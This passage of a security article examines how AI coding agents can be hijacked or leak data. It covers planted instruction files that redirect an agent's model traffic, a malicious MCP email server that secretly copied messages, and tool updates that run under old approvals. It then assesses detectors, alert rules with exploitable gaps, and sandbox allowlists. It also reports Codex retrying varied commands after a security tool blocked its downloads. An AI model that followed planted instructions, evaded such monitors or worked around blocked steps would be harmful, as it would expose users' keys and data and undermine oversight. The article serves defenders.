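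Claude Code once had a flaw that bypassed even this prompt. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports that the security company Check Point found a way to route a developer's session through an attacker's server. Wahooka's *ClawHacked* identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-21852 and explains that a project's settings could change the model's address before the developer agreed to trust the project. Anthropic has fixed it. In Forever's tests, by contrast, the agent changed the setting itself. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agent is supposed to follow instruction files.

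That seems too generous to the companies. Claude Code could presumably refuse to send an Anthropic login token to any host that doesn't belong to Anthropic, and require a separate key for other servers. A redirected agent would then not leak the account token, though its requests would still expose the shop's code. Companies that run their own gateways have a legitimate reason to change the address, and they would have to issue those separate keys.

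For now, the fix is up to users. Forever advises them to read any instruction file they didn't write, keep approval prompts and sandboxes on, and avoid starting agents in the Downloads folder. They should also check the agent's settings for addresses they don't recognise. Anyone who finds a planted file should replace the login token, because a copy of the token keeps working after the file is gone.

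### Which checks work when

Model traffic is an exception to the problem of unstable baselines, because a coding agent normally has only one correct address for its model. If an agent that has always used api.anthropic.com starts sending its model requests elsewhere, the shop should investigate at once, however old or respectable the new domain is. The shop could also lock the provider's address so that neither the agent nor a project file can change it. This would have prevented the redirection in Forever's tests.

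A fixed address blocks a marketplace router only if the developer can't change the address either. The developer chose the router deliberately, perhaps because the provider doesn't serve the developer's country, and may look for a way around the restriction. If a router is unavoidable, Crosley recommends one whose operator the customer has an independent reason to trust, such as an enforceable contract.

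Protecting the configuration works against planted files but not against a router the user chose, because the user intended those settings. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* recommends guarding instruction files against unexpected changes. In NVIDIA's test, a malicious software library wrote such a file, so staying out of the Downloads folder isn't enough. Google Cloud points out that traditional security tools can't recognise plain-language instructions to redirect data. The settings file is easier to check because a program can compare the address in it with the correct one without interpreting any text.

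Signed replies would let a client detect both a router that changed "requests" to "reqeusts" and a server posing as the model, but no major provider offered them when Liu, Shou and colleagues did their study. Under their proposal, the provider would sign the model's name, the tool call and a random number supplied by the client. The client would verify the signature before running anything, and the random number would stop an attacker from reusing an old reply. Email has a comparable system, DKIM, which lets the recipient check that a message came from the domain it names. The signature check would itself need protection, because an attacker could otherwise plant a file instructing the agent to turn it off.

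A router can also change the shop's request before it reaches the model, for example by adding its own instructions. If the model followed them, the provider would sign a harmful tool call as genuine. The client wouldn't notice, because the proposed signature doesn't cover the request. Signing also comes too late to protect secrets. The shop would still have to replace its order-system key, because the router received it in the first request.

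## Approved tools that later send data elsewhere

An agent can also reach an outside API through a ready-made tool, usually on an MCP server. A company might check the tool when installing it, but if the developer changes the code a week later, the agent will probably keep using it under the old approval.

### From catalogue to tool call

Suppose the shop wants its agent to send email as well as texts. The agent or the developer searches a tool catalogue and installs one of the results. The catalogue entry gives either a package to run on the shop's machine or the address of a server that someone else runs. The agent's software then requests a list of tools from the server. Each tool has a name, a definition of its inputs and usually a plain-language description. The model picks a tool based on this text, without seeing the code.

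The model may have many near-identical tools to pick from. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) found 18 tools on different servers that all send an email through Gmail. The tools' GitHub projects had between 0 and 1,015 stars (similar to "likes"), and their developers had last updated them 15 to 480 days earlier.

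Catalogues check little before they list a tool. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the official MCP registry, where anyone can publish a server. The registry largely lacks the safeguards of older package catalogues, such as signatures and automatic malware checks. Of the 17,190 servers that linked to a GitHub project, 2,548 had a link that no longer worked. Yuan, Chen and colleagues explain in *ShieldNet* (2026) that MCP itself mainly checks whether names, inputs and outputs have the right format. It doesn't inspect the code behind them.

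The shop therefore has almost nothing to judge a newly listed tool by, even if the tool's domain is old. Most tools never build much of a record either, since the median server in Kraishan's census had one star.

Popular tools aren't clearly safer. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses and found almost no correlation between stars and the number of findings. Only the most popular tenth did noticeably better, with serious findings in 7.5% of servers compared with 11.1% overall. These were mostly careless settings, such as a server that accepts requests without a password, so the result is weak evidence about which tools are malicious. The scanner found no hidden instructions in any tool description, but it had no rule for detecting a tool that adds a secret recipient to an email.

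### More than 120,000 projects

The largest count of MCP servers so far comes from Tang and colleagues, who collected 414,733 entries from 17 catalogues. They discarded entries that didn't lead to a working public project with code, which left 368,754, then merged entries that pointed to the same project, which left 124,267 projects. One Chinese catalogue, mcpmarket.cn, had 134,905 valid entries, more than the number of distinct projects in all 17, so it must list many projects more than once or include several servers from one project. The count leaves out servers whose code isn't public.

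The catalogues' growth rate is harder to estimate. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) counted 67,057 servers in mid-2025, but in far fewer catalogues. Smithery, which appears in both counts, went from fewer than 8,000 servers to 10,338 entries, much slower growth than in the totals, though the two studies filtered entries differently. The official registry's earliest records date from September 2025, and by August 2026 it held 21,643 servers, or about 2,000 new listings a month, some of them for servers that already existed elsewhere.

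Coding agents now help write many of these tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new public MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Both honest developers and attackers can now make a believable tool with little effort.

### Listings that change under the same name

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 registry servers that had more than one. In 40.6% of them, the description or destination changed at least once while the identifiers stayed the same. Most of these changes were probably harmless rewording, because 36.4% of the servers had edited their descriptions. The more worrying changes were at 370 servers (4.2%), which moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the agent's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

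Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. This time presumably runs from first publication, and many developers probably fix mistakes on launch day. A company that installs the server a month later would review the corrected version, so Kraishan goes too far in concluding that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day.

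The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a tool can start doing something different without any change to its listing. Kraishan recommends that the registry record them and that a server's move to a new host require the user's consent. Until then, the agent's software could store the host and the package's checksum at first use and warn the user if either changes. A warning about hosts would have caught the 370 moves but not the best-known malicious MCP server.

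### postmark-mcp

Postmark sends email for other companies' software, and its developers publish an MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 someone copied that code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp, impersonating Postmark, which had never published the server there. Koi, which discovered the theft, reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that copied outgoing emails to an address at giftshop.club.

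OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) compares versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and finds that the added recipient is the only notable difference.

The package was clean for about two days before the malicious version came out. Snyk dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September. This doesn't fit Koi's account, which gives no release dates and describes a tool that users come to trust, perhaps over months, before it turns malicious. Users probably trusted the package more for its name than for its record.

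Koi's download figure is also misleading. Koi says developers downloaded the package 1,500 times "every single week", while The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643. Both can be true only because the package was on npm for about ten days. Koi estimates that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, at 300 organisations that together lost between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. This counts every active download as a separate organisation. Mirrors and security scanners, which download new packages automatically, probably also inflated the total, because the package went through so many versions in two days. Koi calls the estimate a guess, and neither Koi nor Snyk identifies a victim.

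Even on an infected machine, the tool may not have copied every email. Snyk reproduces the code of version 1.0.18, which has one function for ordinary emails and another for emails built from a template. Only the function for ordinary emails contains the extra recipient. Companies often use templates for password resets and invoices, which Koi gives as examples of stolen messages.

### Why the network looked normal

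To send an email, the tool sends Postmark's API a request with fields for the sender, recipient, subject and text. The malicious version also filled in the API's "Bcc" field, which adds a copy that the main recipient can't see. The shop's machine would have sent one request to Postmark, as it did for every other email, and Postmark's servers would then have delivered the copy to giftshop.club.

A monitor on the shop's network would have detected nothing unusual, because the machine didn't look up or connect to giftshop.club and Postmark's host would already have been in the baseline. An allowlist would have had to include that host for the tool to work. The agent's transcript wouldn't have helped either, because the tool returned only the message's number, main recipient and subject.

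Snyk advised users to block traffic to giftshop.club. That might be a sensible precaution against other code by the same author, but it wouldn't have stopped the copied emails, because Postmark's servers sent them. Uninstalling the package did stop them. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but existing installations kept working.

The evidence was in the content of the request. A company proxy that decrypts traffic could have compared the recipients with those the agent had asked for. The shop could also have found the address in its email logs, which Koi and Snyk both tell users to check. If something had prompted a review, the reviewer would have found only one new line between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16.

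### Old permission, new code

Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this missing review the "tool update gap" in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. They studied seven agent programs and found that each could run a tool's new code under permissions granted to the old code. The table shows how each program loaded the update, and the permission settings in a test where the tool secretly edited a file.

| Agent program | How it loaded the new code | Permission that stayed in force |
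|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Replaced the server process and refreshed the tool list | Trust in the project folder for that session |
| Codex CLI | Reloaded the server | Trust in the project folder and saved permission rules |
| Claude Code | Registered the server again | Default permission mode |
| DeepSeek Harness | Reloaded the plugin in a new window and restored the session | The plugin's registration in the project |
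| OpenCode | Reconnected to the server | A list of allowed tools |
| Pi | Reloaded the tool | Trust in the project folder |
| Goose | Relaunched the extension | Automatic mode |

Gemini CLI and Codex CLI still required confirmation for individual calls. Users could refuse a call, but the prompt doesn't show that the code behind the tool has changed. The researchers also chose some of the settings themselves, and not all of the settings match the defaults a new user would get. They triggered each update themselves, so the tests don't measure how often these programs update tools unprompted.

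The paper's main test tool tidied up text files. The first version did only that. The second kept the same name, description and inputs, and still tidied the text, but it also sent a fake password file to a test server, placed an order through a test API, or overwrote a research note. Across 2,100 tasks, the hidden action succeeded in practically all of them (100.0% after rounding), and the user got the correct text in 99.6%. The paper's headline success rate of 97.6% also includes tests with other models and tools. In one batch of those tests, the model sometimes passed badly formatted data to the tool, so neither the normal task nor the hidden action ran.

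A success rate near 100% is expected, because the hidden action was ordinary program code that ran with the tool, without any further decision by the model. For comparison, the researchers put a malicious instruction to make an extra call in the tool's description instead. This worked in only 20.2% of tasks, and the rate varied a lot between programs. Claude Code made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none, although both used the same model.

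The researchers had also added a code review before a tool's first use. In every round, this review stopped the malicious version from running if they submitted it first, but if they submitted a clean version first, the review approved it and did not check the malicious update that followed. None of the seven programs includes this review by default, so an attacker doesn't need to start with a clean version when the user installs tools without a review.

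### Trying to review every update

Kan and colleagues then tested three ways of checking updates. The first rejected any update that changed a file by more than a set limit. Malicious changes can be small, so a limit strict enough to stop all three hidden actions also rejected 22 of 40 legitimate updates, including every one that added a feature.

In the second, a language model reviewed the new code. It rejected 98.3% of the malicious updates when the code was readable, but only 6.7% after the researchers scrambled the code with PyArmor, a product that developers use to protect Python programs from copying. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, rejected all three scrambled attacks, but also rejected all 20 scrambled legitimate updates. For a small shop, refusing scrambled code from developers it doesn't know still seems a reasonable rule.

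The third check ran the tool in an isolated environment and watched what it did. It raised an alert in all 30 tests of malicious versions and in none of the 30 tests of clean ones, whether or not the code was scrambled. But a version that detected the test environment held back its attack until normal use. Kan and colleagues also object to the time and expense, which averaged 113 seconds and less than one US cent per check. That could add up for a catalogue with a million tools, but it's hardly an obstacle for a company with twenty.

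Kan and colleagues propose, but don't test, a design that ties approval to the exact code someone examined. The agent's software would compute a hash of the tool and everything it depends on, and if the hash changed, the approval would lapse. Signed records would show who published the code and how they built it. Because a trusted developer can also sign malicious code, the agent's software would limit what each tool may do while it runs.

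The first part would probably have helped against postmark-mcp, since version 1.0.16 would have needed a new approval and the reviewer would have had only one new line to check. The limits on running tools would have had to cover email recipients as well as hosts, because the tool needed access to Postmark anyway. As with ParcelPing's API, a hash doesn't help when a tool runs on someone else's server.

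Re-approval also takes time. The 8,900 servers in Kraishan's comparison went through 37,160 version changes in less than a year, or about four each. A company using twenty such servers might have to approve more than eighty updates a year, and a person who approves that many may stop reading them.

Skills have the same weakness. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Researchers have found malicious skills in public catalogues. Kan and colleagues describe two techniques that rely on text. One hides malicious steps in examples and templates that the agent is likely to copy. The other uses instructions that lead the agent to write malicious code, so the skill itself contains none. A hash would show that a skill's text had changed, but a reviewer would still have to work out what an agent would do after reading it.

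### Looking for poisoned tools in network traffic

Yuan and colleagues' system, ShieldNet, ignores the tool's description and code and examines the traffic that the tool produces. It works in four steps:

1. A proxy on the same machine decrypts web traffic, while a second program records all the network packets. ShieldNet blocks QUIC, a newer web protocol that could otherwise bypass the proxy.
2. ShieldNet turns the packets into a list of events, such as a DNS query or the start of an encrypted connection. Each event has a time, a source, a destination and a few technical details.
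3. It inserts the decrypted web requests and replies into the list in order of time.
4. A small language model reads the list as text and labels it either harmless or as one of the known types of attack.

In live use, the model rereads the latest 100 events each time 50 new ones arrive. The researchers trained it on about 6,000 examples.

In the test, a coding agent inserted attack scripts into the tools of more than a hundred real MCP servers. The scripts used 29 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An agent then called both clean and altered tools, which gave nearly 20,000 combinations of server, tool and technique.

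The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of attacks that the system catches. With P for precision and R for recall, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert. These are the results for individual traffic recordings:

| Method | F1 | False positive rate | Added running time |
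|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldNet | 0.995 | 0.8% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the same traffic | 0.757 | 12.6% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the tool's inputs and outputs | 0.011 | 0.5% | 11% |
| Suricata, a standard intrusion detector | 0.062 | 0.0% | 69% |
| Safe-NID, another intrusion detector | 0.974 | 100.0% | 40% |

Safe-NID flagged every harmless recording and still had an F1 score of 0.974. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of attacks in the test. An F1 of 0.974 therefore implies that about 95% of the recordings were attacks. When attacks are that common, false alarms barely lower F1, so the false positive rate is a better guide to what a user would experience.

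At ShieldNet's false positive rate of 0.8% per recording, an agent that makes 300 tool calls a day would set off two or three false alarms daily. If one call in 10,000 were malicious, ShieldNet would raise about 80 false alarms for each real attack, and its F1 would fall to around 0.02. Its false positive rate per tool was higher, at 2.2%, because a single flagged recording was enough to flag the whole tool.

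ShieldNet also did well on servers and attacks it wasn't trained on. On 17 new categories of server, its F1 was 0.998 with 2.6% false positives. On three new attack techniques, its F1 ranged from 0.949 to 0.982. Yuan and colleagues think this is because the model learned what harmless traffic looks like.

A simpler explanation may be that the model learned to spot a marker in the attack scripts. Every script included one, such as a "ping" to another machine, so that the researchers could confirm that the attack had run. Attacks with unfamiliar techniques carried markers too, so those tests can't rule this out, and the researchers don't report removing the markers before training. A test without them would be fairly easy and would settle the question.

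Some of the attacks also generated much more network traffic than real data theft would need. In one published example, a tool that tells the time sends dozens of requests to a network device to copy its configuration. A real attacker might send stolen data out in a single ordinary web request. The benchmark doesn't include attackers who know about ShieldNet and adapt to it. The researchers demonstrated the system live with Claude Code, but they don't report an error rate from everyday work, where a developer's laptop produces far more varied traffic than a test container does. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that ShieldNet also can't detect purely local damage, such as a deleted file.

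Yuan and colleagues' detector depends heavily on decryption. Without it, the false positive rate per tool rose from 2.2% to 89.6%, because harmless encrypted traffic looked like theft. Even with decryption, the detector might have missed postmark-mcp. For a decrypted request, Yuan and colleagues list the method, host, path and status, and the malicious version changed none of these. It added one field to the request body to send the stolen copy.

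## An alert for AI tools that contact a new domain

A simpler kind of detector checks only whether the destination is new, not what the traffic contains. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025) does this for AI tools, but only on Macs. It is a ready-made search in the software Elastic sells, which collects logs from a company's machines and searches them for signs of attack. Elastic wrote the rule to catch agents that an outsider has turned against their users through prompt injection, a malicious MCP server or a poisoned plugin.

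### How the rule works

Suppose the shop's developer uses a Mac, and Claude Code opens ParcelPing's documentation. The rule has five steps:

1. Elastic's monitoring software records the attempted connection, with the domain and the name of the process (the running program) that made it.
2. The rule runs every five minutes, according to Elastic, and searches the latest nine minutes of records. The overlap presumably allows for records that arrive late.
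3. It keeps only connections from 38 named processes. These include Claude, Codex and the code editor Cursor, programs such as Ollama that run models locally, and general tools such as npx, which developers often use to start MCP servers.
4. It discards connections to any domain that matches one of 106 excluded patterns, such as anthropic.com or *.google.com.
5. It looks for each remaining domain in the past seven days of records. If the domain isn't there, the rule raises an alert.

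Elastic calls this a "new terms" rule. It alerts when destination.domain contains a value that hasn't appeared in the previous seven days ("now-7d" in the rule file).

Because the rule tracks only the domain, all the company's Macs share one baseline. If a colleague's copy of Cursor contacted ParcelPing on Monday, Claude Code can contact it on Wednesday without an alert. Elastic's *New terms rules* explains that a rule can track combinations of up to three fields, so the shop could instead track each pair of machine and domain and get an alert for every Mac that contacted ParcelPing.

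The rule also checks only a short period of history, so an agent that fetches exchange rates from the same site on the first of every month would set off an alert every month. Elastic warns that windows of one to seven days can produce more false positives, because familiar but infrequent events look new again.

Each alert has medium severity and a risk score of 47. Elastic's documentation uses the same two values in examples of other rules, so 47 looks like a standard setting rather than an estimate of how likely an attack is.

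The analyst who receives the alert also gets a list of things to check, which Elastic publishes with the rule:

- whether the domain belongs to a legitimate AI service, a content network or a package catalogue
- which plugin, MCP server or user prompt caused the connection
- whether the domain is newly registered, has a suspicious ending or has a poor reputation
- whether the timing fits something the user was doing
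- what kind of traffic went to the domain and came back
- whether other machines have contacted it
- whether somebody recently added an MCP server or plugin to the tool's settings
- whether the tool created or downloaded files at about the same time

Domain age enters only at this point, since the rule itself has no information about it.

### What the exclusions hide

The version Elastic published in December 2025 excluded 69 patterns. By September 2026, there were 106. The additions include the research archive arxiv.org, the payment company Stripe and the MCP servers of Slack, Notion and Linear. Most of these additions probably stopped repeated false alarms.

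Some of the patterns cover domains that thousands of unrelated parties share. Any GitHub user can publish a website under github.io, and any Amazon customer can run an API or store files under amazonaws.com. If ParcelPing used one of Amazon's default addresses instead of its own domain, the rule would never flag it. The list also excludes *.githubusercontent.com, so the rule would have ignored the download in the tj-actions attack even if it had happened on a Mac.

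For the three MCP servers, Elastic excluded only the exact host, such as mcp.slack.com. The shop could do the same for shared hosting by excluding its own storage address at Amazon but not everyone else's. That would hide less traffic from the alert, but somebody would have to maintain the list, and harmless sites on Amazon's servers would set off alerts again.

One exclusion looks like a mistake. The first version excluded *.datadoghq.com, for the monitoring company Datadog, but the current version has *datadoghq.com, without the first dot. Elastic may have wanted to exclude datadoghq.com itself, but the new pattern also matches any longer name with the same ending, such as my-datadoghq.com, which an attacker could try to register.

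### Requests from processes with other names

The list of process names leaves a bigger gap. In *AI coding agents are running on your machines* (2026), Hernández and Lo Prete of the security company Sysdig recorded what Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex do at the operating-system level. For each command the model issues, the agent starts a short-lived shell to run it. In one session, this happened five times in ten seconds and involved 64 program starts.

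If the agent tests ParcelPing's API by running curl in such a shell, curl makes the connection, and curl isn't one of the 38 processes. The rule could flag Claude Code for reading ParcelPing's documentation but miss the request that contains the order-system key. It may also miss much of what Gemini CLI does. Hernández and Lo Prete found that Gemini CLI runs inside Node, a general program for running JavaScript, so the record may show "node" where the rule lists "gemini-cli". Adding node and curl to the list would cover these cases, but it would also match a lot of software unrelated to AI.

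A detector could instead look for behaviour typical of agents, such as a process that keeps a connection open and starts shells. *Detecting Shadow AI* tested two such rules on "behavioural twins", programs that act like an agent but talk to a service that isn't an AI model. Both rules flagged every twin. The test was small and ran on one workstation, but the problem is probably general, because package installers and administrators' scripts also connect to remote services and run commands. The paper's proposed detector also checks which service the process connects to, and it flagged none of the twins.

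The rule also raises no alert when an agent connects directly to an IP address, because there is no domain name to compare with the history.

### Why agents keep contacting new domains

Unlike a build job, an agent contacts different domains depending on what people ask it to do. Hernández and Lo Prete describe agents as "closer to interactive users than to conventional programs", because nobody can tell from the program which files and sites an agent will need. If the developer asks for a comparison of parcel-tracking services, the agent may open twenty websites that nobody at the shop has visited. Elastic acknowledges in its notes on the rule that developers who test new integrations or MCP servers will "naturally" cause alerts.

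People cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Elastic warns that somebody who opens a rarely visited support page may trigger *Unusual Network Destination Domain Name*, a machine-learning rule that isn't specific to AI tools. An agent can open such pages much faster. Elastic also limits the first-contact rule to 100 alerts per run, so a very busy research task could in principle crowd out the alert that mattered.

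Figures for how many alerts companies get are hard to find. Elastic labels the rule "Noise: Medium" and "Profile: Recommended". Elastic's *Prebuilt rule components* explains that these labels come from data across all its customers' installations and that companies can switch on recommended rules without much tuning. Elastic must therefore have the counts, but it publishes only the noise category.

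Other vendors' figures don't measure how often an alert for new domains would fire. The rules that Hernández and Lo Prete describe cover installing an agent, reading an agent's settings from outside, reading sensitive files, and switching off safety controls. None of them detects first contact with a domain, and the article gives no alert rates. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers one week of June 2026 on Windows machines and counts how often AI agents set off rules written for human attackers. Command-and-control rules accounted for 34.0% of hits among the "silent" rules, which record activity without blocking it. Sophos measures the shares by number of machines but doesn't give that number, and the command-and-control category covers more than new domains.

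An example from Sophos shows how suspicious an agent doing legitimate work can look. Codex was trying to download a Python installer from python.org, a legitimate site. Sophos' software blocked the first attempt because Codex used a Windows certificate tool that attackers often use for downloads. Codex tried several variations and then switched to another tool that attackers favour, which the software also blocked.

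### Two thousand first contacts a day

Without published counts, this calculation uses assumed figures. Suppose a large company's agents make 2,000 first contacts a day and 1 in 5,000 of them is malicious. That is an average of two malicious contacts every five days. If every first contact triggered an alert, 99.98% of the alerts would be false.

Now suppose the company keeps only the young domains, for example those under 30 days old. Assume that these make up 50% of the malicious contacts and 2% of the harmless ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a contact with a young domain is malicious:

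P(malicious | young) = P(young | malicious) × P(malicious) / P(young)

The denominator is the probability that any first contact goes to a young domain, whether malicious or harmless:

P(young) = (0.5 × 0.0002) + (0.02 × 0.9998) ≈ 0.0201

The result is 0.0001 / 0.0201, or about 0.5%. The table shows the same calculation in contacts per day and adds a step in which the company also requires a second warning sign, assumed to appear in 80% of the remaining malicious contacts and 5% of the harmless ones.

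| Contacts kept | Malicious per day | Harmless per day | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first contacts | 0.4 | 1,999.6 | 0.02% |
| Young domains | 0.2 | 40.0 | 0.5% |
| Young domains with a second sign | 0.16 | 2.0 | 7% |

The age filter makes each alert 25 times as likely to be true, but it still leaves about 40 alerts a day, with only one true alert every five days. If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, the company spends almost seven hours a day on them, or about 33 hours for each attack it finds. An analyst who has closed 150 harmless alerts in a row will probably look less carefully at the next one. The filter also misses the half of attacks that use older domains.

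At 0.5%, an alert justifies quick automatic checks, such as looking up the domain's registrar and searching the agent's log for the page that recommended it, but not waking somebody at night or cancelling every key on the machine. A person can then look at the few contacts that still seem odd. If the agent has just sent a valuable key, the shop might reasonably replace it without waiting for proof, since issuing a new one takes little effort.

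The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 1 in 500 first contacts were malicious, about 5% of the alerts on young domains would be true. If only 0.5% of harmless contacts went to young domains, there would be about ten alerts a day and 2% would be true. Interisle's finding that 10% of new generic domains were on blocklists can't replace the 0.5%, because it covers all registrations, and agents don't choose domains at random. If one in ten of the young domains that agents contact were malicious, the company would see about four true alerts a day, a much more serious problem than this example assumes.

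The 7% in the table is based on the assumption that the second sign is equally common on young and old domains, both among malicious contacts and among harmless ones. A poor reputation score wouldn't meet that condition, because many filters give domains worse scores for being new. Checking both age and reputation might therefore count the same evidence twice. A sign from a different source, such as the agent reading a file of passwords just before the connection, would probably add more information.

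### DNS lookups as an early signal

Chiao and Gibbs, who work for the domain-data company WHOIS API, argue that defenders should focus on DNS lookups, the first visible sign that an agent is considering a service. They add that ordinary security software looks for malicious programs, but the agent is a legitimate program that may be about to trust the wrong service.

They add that nobody can judge a new domain in isolation, because legitimate services start on new domains too. They recommend combining the domain's age with the history of its IP address, the reputation of its hosting company and the other sites hosted nearby. Their employer sells this kind of data, but the calculation above supports their recommendation, because age alone produces far too many false alerts.

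The DNS lookup also gives little warning, because the connection normally follows within a fraction of a second. Only an automatic control, such as a DNS server that refuses to answer, can stop the connection in that time. Elastic's rule is too late to stop it, because it works from connection attempts and runs every five minutes. By the time the analyst sees the alert, ParcelPing may have had the key for several minutes.

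DNS records also have gaps. A company's DNS server usually knows which machine made a lookup but not which process, so distinguishing Claude Code from a browser requires software on the machine itself. Some programs also send encrypted lookups to a public service, which keeps those lookups out of the company's DNS logs. One such service uses cloudflare-dns.com, a domain on Elastic's exclusion list.

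Even so, DNS records are useful in later investigations. Many services share a content delivery network's IP addresses, so an address alone often doesn't identify the service. *Detecting Shadow AI* found that its detector could name such a destination only while Windows still had the lookup cached, which was for one to five minutes. If the shop stores each lookup as it happens, an investigator can still find the name a week later.

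### Adding other evidence

The best measurements of how often machines in a large company contact new domains are from long before AI agents. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (Oprea, Li and colleagues, 2014) studied the web traffic of a company with over 100,000 machines. It used January 2014 to build a history of contacted domains. In February, about 50,000 domains a day were "rare", meaning that no machine had contacted them before and fewer than ten did that day.

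Their system narrowed these down in three stages:

1. It looked for machines that contacted a rare domain at regular intervals, as malware often does when it checks for new instructions.
2. It scored those domains on further signs, including how many machines contacted them, how old they were, how soon their registration would expire, whether the requests came from a link on another page, and whether the program identified itself by an unusual name. Domain age and the unusual program name were the most informative.
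3. Starting from the worst domains, it searched for related ones that the same machines had contacted at about the same time or that were hosted at nearby addresses. In a second version of this search, the researchers started from 28 domains that the company's security team already knew about.

The system flagged 375 domains in February, or roughly one for every 3,700 rare domains. The researchers confirmed 289 of them (77%) as malicious or suspicious, and VirusTotal had still not reported 98 of these several months later. "Suspicious" included parked sites and sites that no longer responded, so fewer than 77% were definitely malicious.

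When the researchers tested the scoring stage on data from the second half of February, it also missed 45% of the regularly contacted domains that VirusTotal had reported. The same setting wrongly flagged 11.5% of the others.

The approach seems sound for agents, but the warning signs would need to change. If an agent sends ParcelPing only one request, there is no regular timing to detect. Agents also rarely follow links the way a browser does, so the lack of a link, which counted as suspicious in 2014, would apply to nearly all their requests.

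Another Elastic rule, *GenAI Process Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain* (2025), adds evidence by flagging AI tools that contact domains with endings criminals often use. It covers Windows as well as macOS. Its list of endings fits poorly with Interisle's figures for 2025. It includes .xyz, where blocklists had flagged a slightly smaller share of new domains than under .com, and leaves out .mobi, where they had flagged well over half. In its notes, Elastic predicts a low volume of alerts, but the rule has the same "Noise: Medium" label as the first-contact rule.

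Elastic's *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* detects when an AI tool encodes or compresses data and then makes a connection. Another rule (Elastic, 2026) triggers on at least two different kinds of alert from processes that the same AI tool started, directly or through other programs, and Elastic rates this combination critical, with a score of 99. This rule follows the chain of processes, so it can connect curl to Claude Code. But it counts only alerts from Elastic's software on the machine, such as malware detections, and not first-contact alerts. The shop itself would have to combine first-contact alerts with the ones this rule counts.

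Even several signs together may not settle a case. Elastic describes a Mac running Claude Code in July 2026 with approval prompts switched off. Commands run under the agent sent a username and password to a web address from a free tunnel service, which makes a program on a laptop reachable from the internet. They then downloaded a summary of spending, opened a second tunnel and installed background programs to keep the connection alive. Elastic's investigators found the machine through the domain's poor reputation and, separately, through a group of alerts about behaviour.

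All of this could be an attack or a developer using an agent to reach a private dashboard from elsewhere. Elastic didn't determine which. It advises analysts to reconstruct the whole session before relying on a domain's reputation, and to record both explanations if the evidence supports both. The first-contact rule isn't among the alerts Elastic lists for this machine, possibly because shells and their commands, not Claude itself, made the connections.

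## Blocking every destination that has not been approved

A default-deny policy blocks every outgoing connection except those to destinations on an allowlist, whereas alerts about new domains usually come too late to stop a request. The work shifts from investigating alerts to deciding which destinations to allow. An approved service can still misuse the data it receives.

### How OpenShell decides

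OpenShell is NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the machine. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, an agent in the sandbox has no direct route to the internet. Its connections go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each one against a policy file. Each named entry in the file lists endpoints and programs. The proxy allows a connection only if its host, port and program all appear in the same entry.

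An empty policy blocks everything, including the agent's calls to its own model. If a planted instruction file redirects the agent's model traffic to an attacker's server, the proxy refuses the connection because the server isn't on the approved list. Some addresses stay blocked whatever the policy contains, such as the one where cloud machines can fetch their own credentials.

An entry can name the program that opens the connection or one that launched that program. An entry for Claude Code also covers curl when Claude Code runs it, a case that Elastic's first-contact alert misses. OpenShell also hashes each listed program when it first sees the program run. If the file later changes, OpenShell refuses its connections, so an attacker can't connect to the outside by replacing an approved program with another of the same name. After a legitimate update, the operator has to restart part of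 the sandbox.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why checks by the agent's own software aren't enough. The software can inspect a command before it runs, but it can't monitor what other programs do once the command starts them. Network limits also depend on file limits because, as Anthropic points out, an agent that can change any file on the machine could easily escape the sandbox and reach the network.

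### Three requests through one policy

Suppose the shop's agent has to read orders from an order system at api.orders.example (another invented address). The network part of its policy could look like this, leaving out the entry for the agent's model:

```yaml
version: 1
network_policies:
  order_system:
    endpoints:
      - host: api.orders.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
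        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: "/v1/orders/**"
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/claude
```

Web requests have a method, which tells the server what kind of action the client wants. GET normally reads something, POST sends or creates something, and DELETE removes it. The line "protocol: rest" makes the proxy check each request's method and path, and the rule allows only GET requests for orders. The agent now makes three requests:

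1. It reads order 1042 with a GET request to api.orders.example. The host, port and program match the entry, so the proxy accepts the connection. The proxy then decrypts the request, finds that the method and path match the rule, and forwards it.
2. It tries to send a text with a POST request to api.parcelping.example. No entry contains that host, so the proxy refuses the connection and the agent gets an error. The proxy looks up a host's numeric address only after the policy has allowed the connection, so ParcelPing shouldn't receive even a DNS query. The log records the host, the port, the program and the reason.
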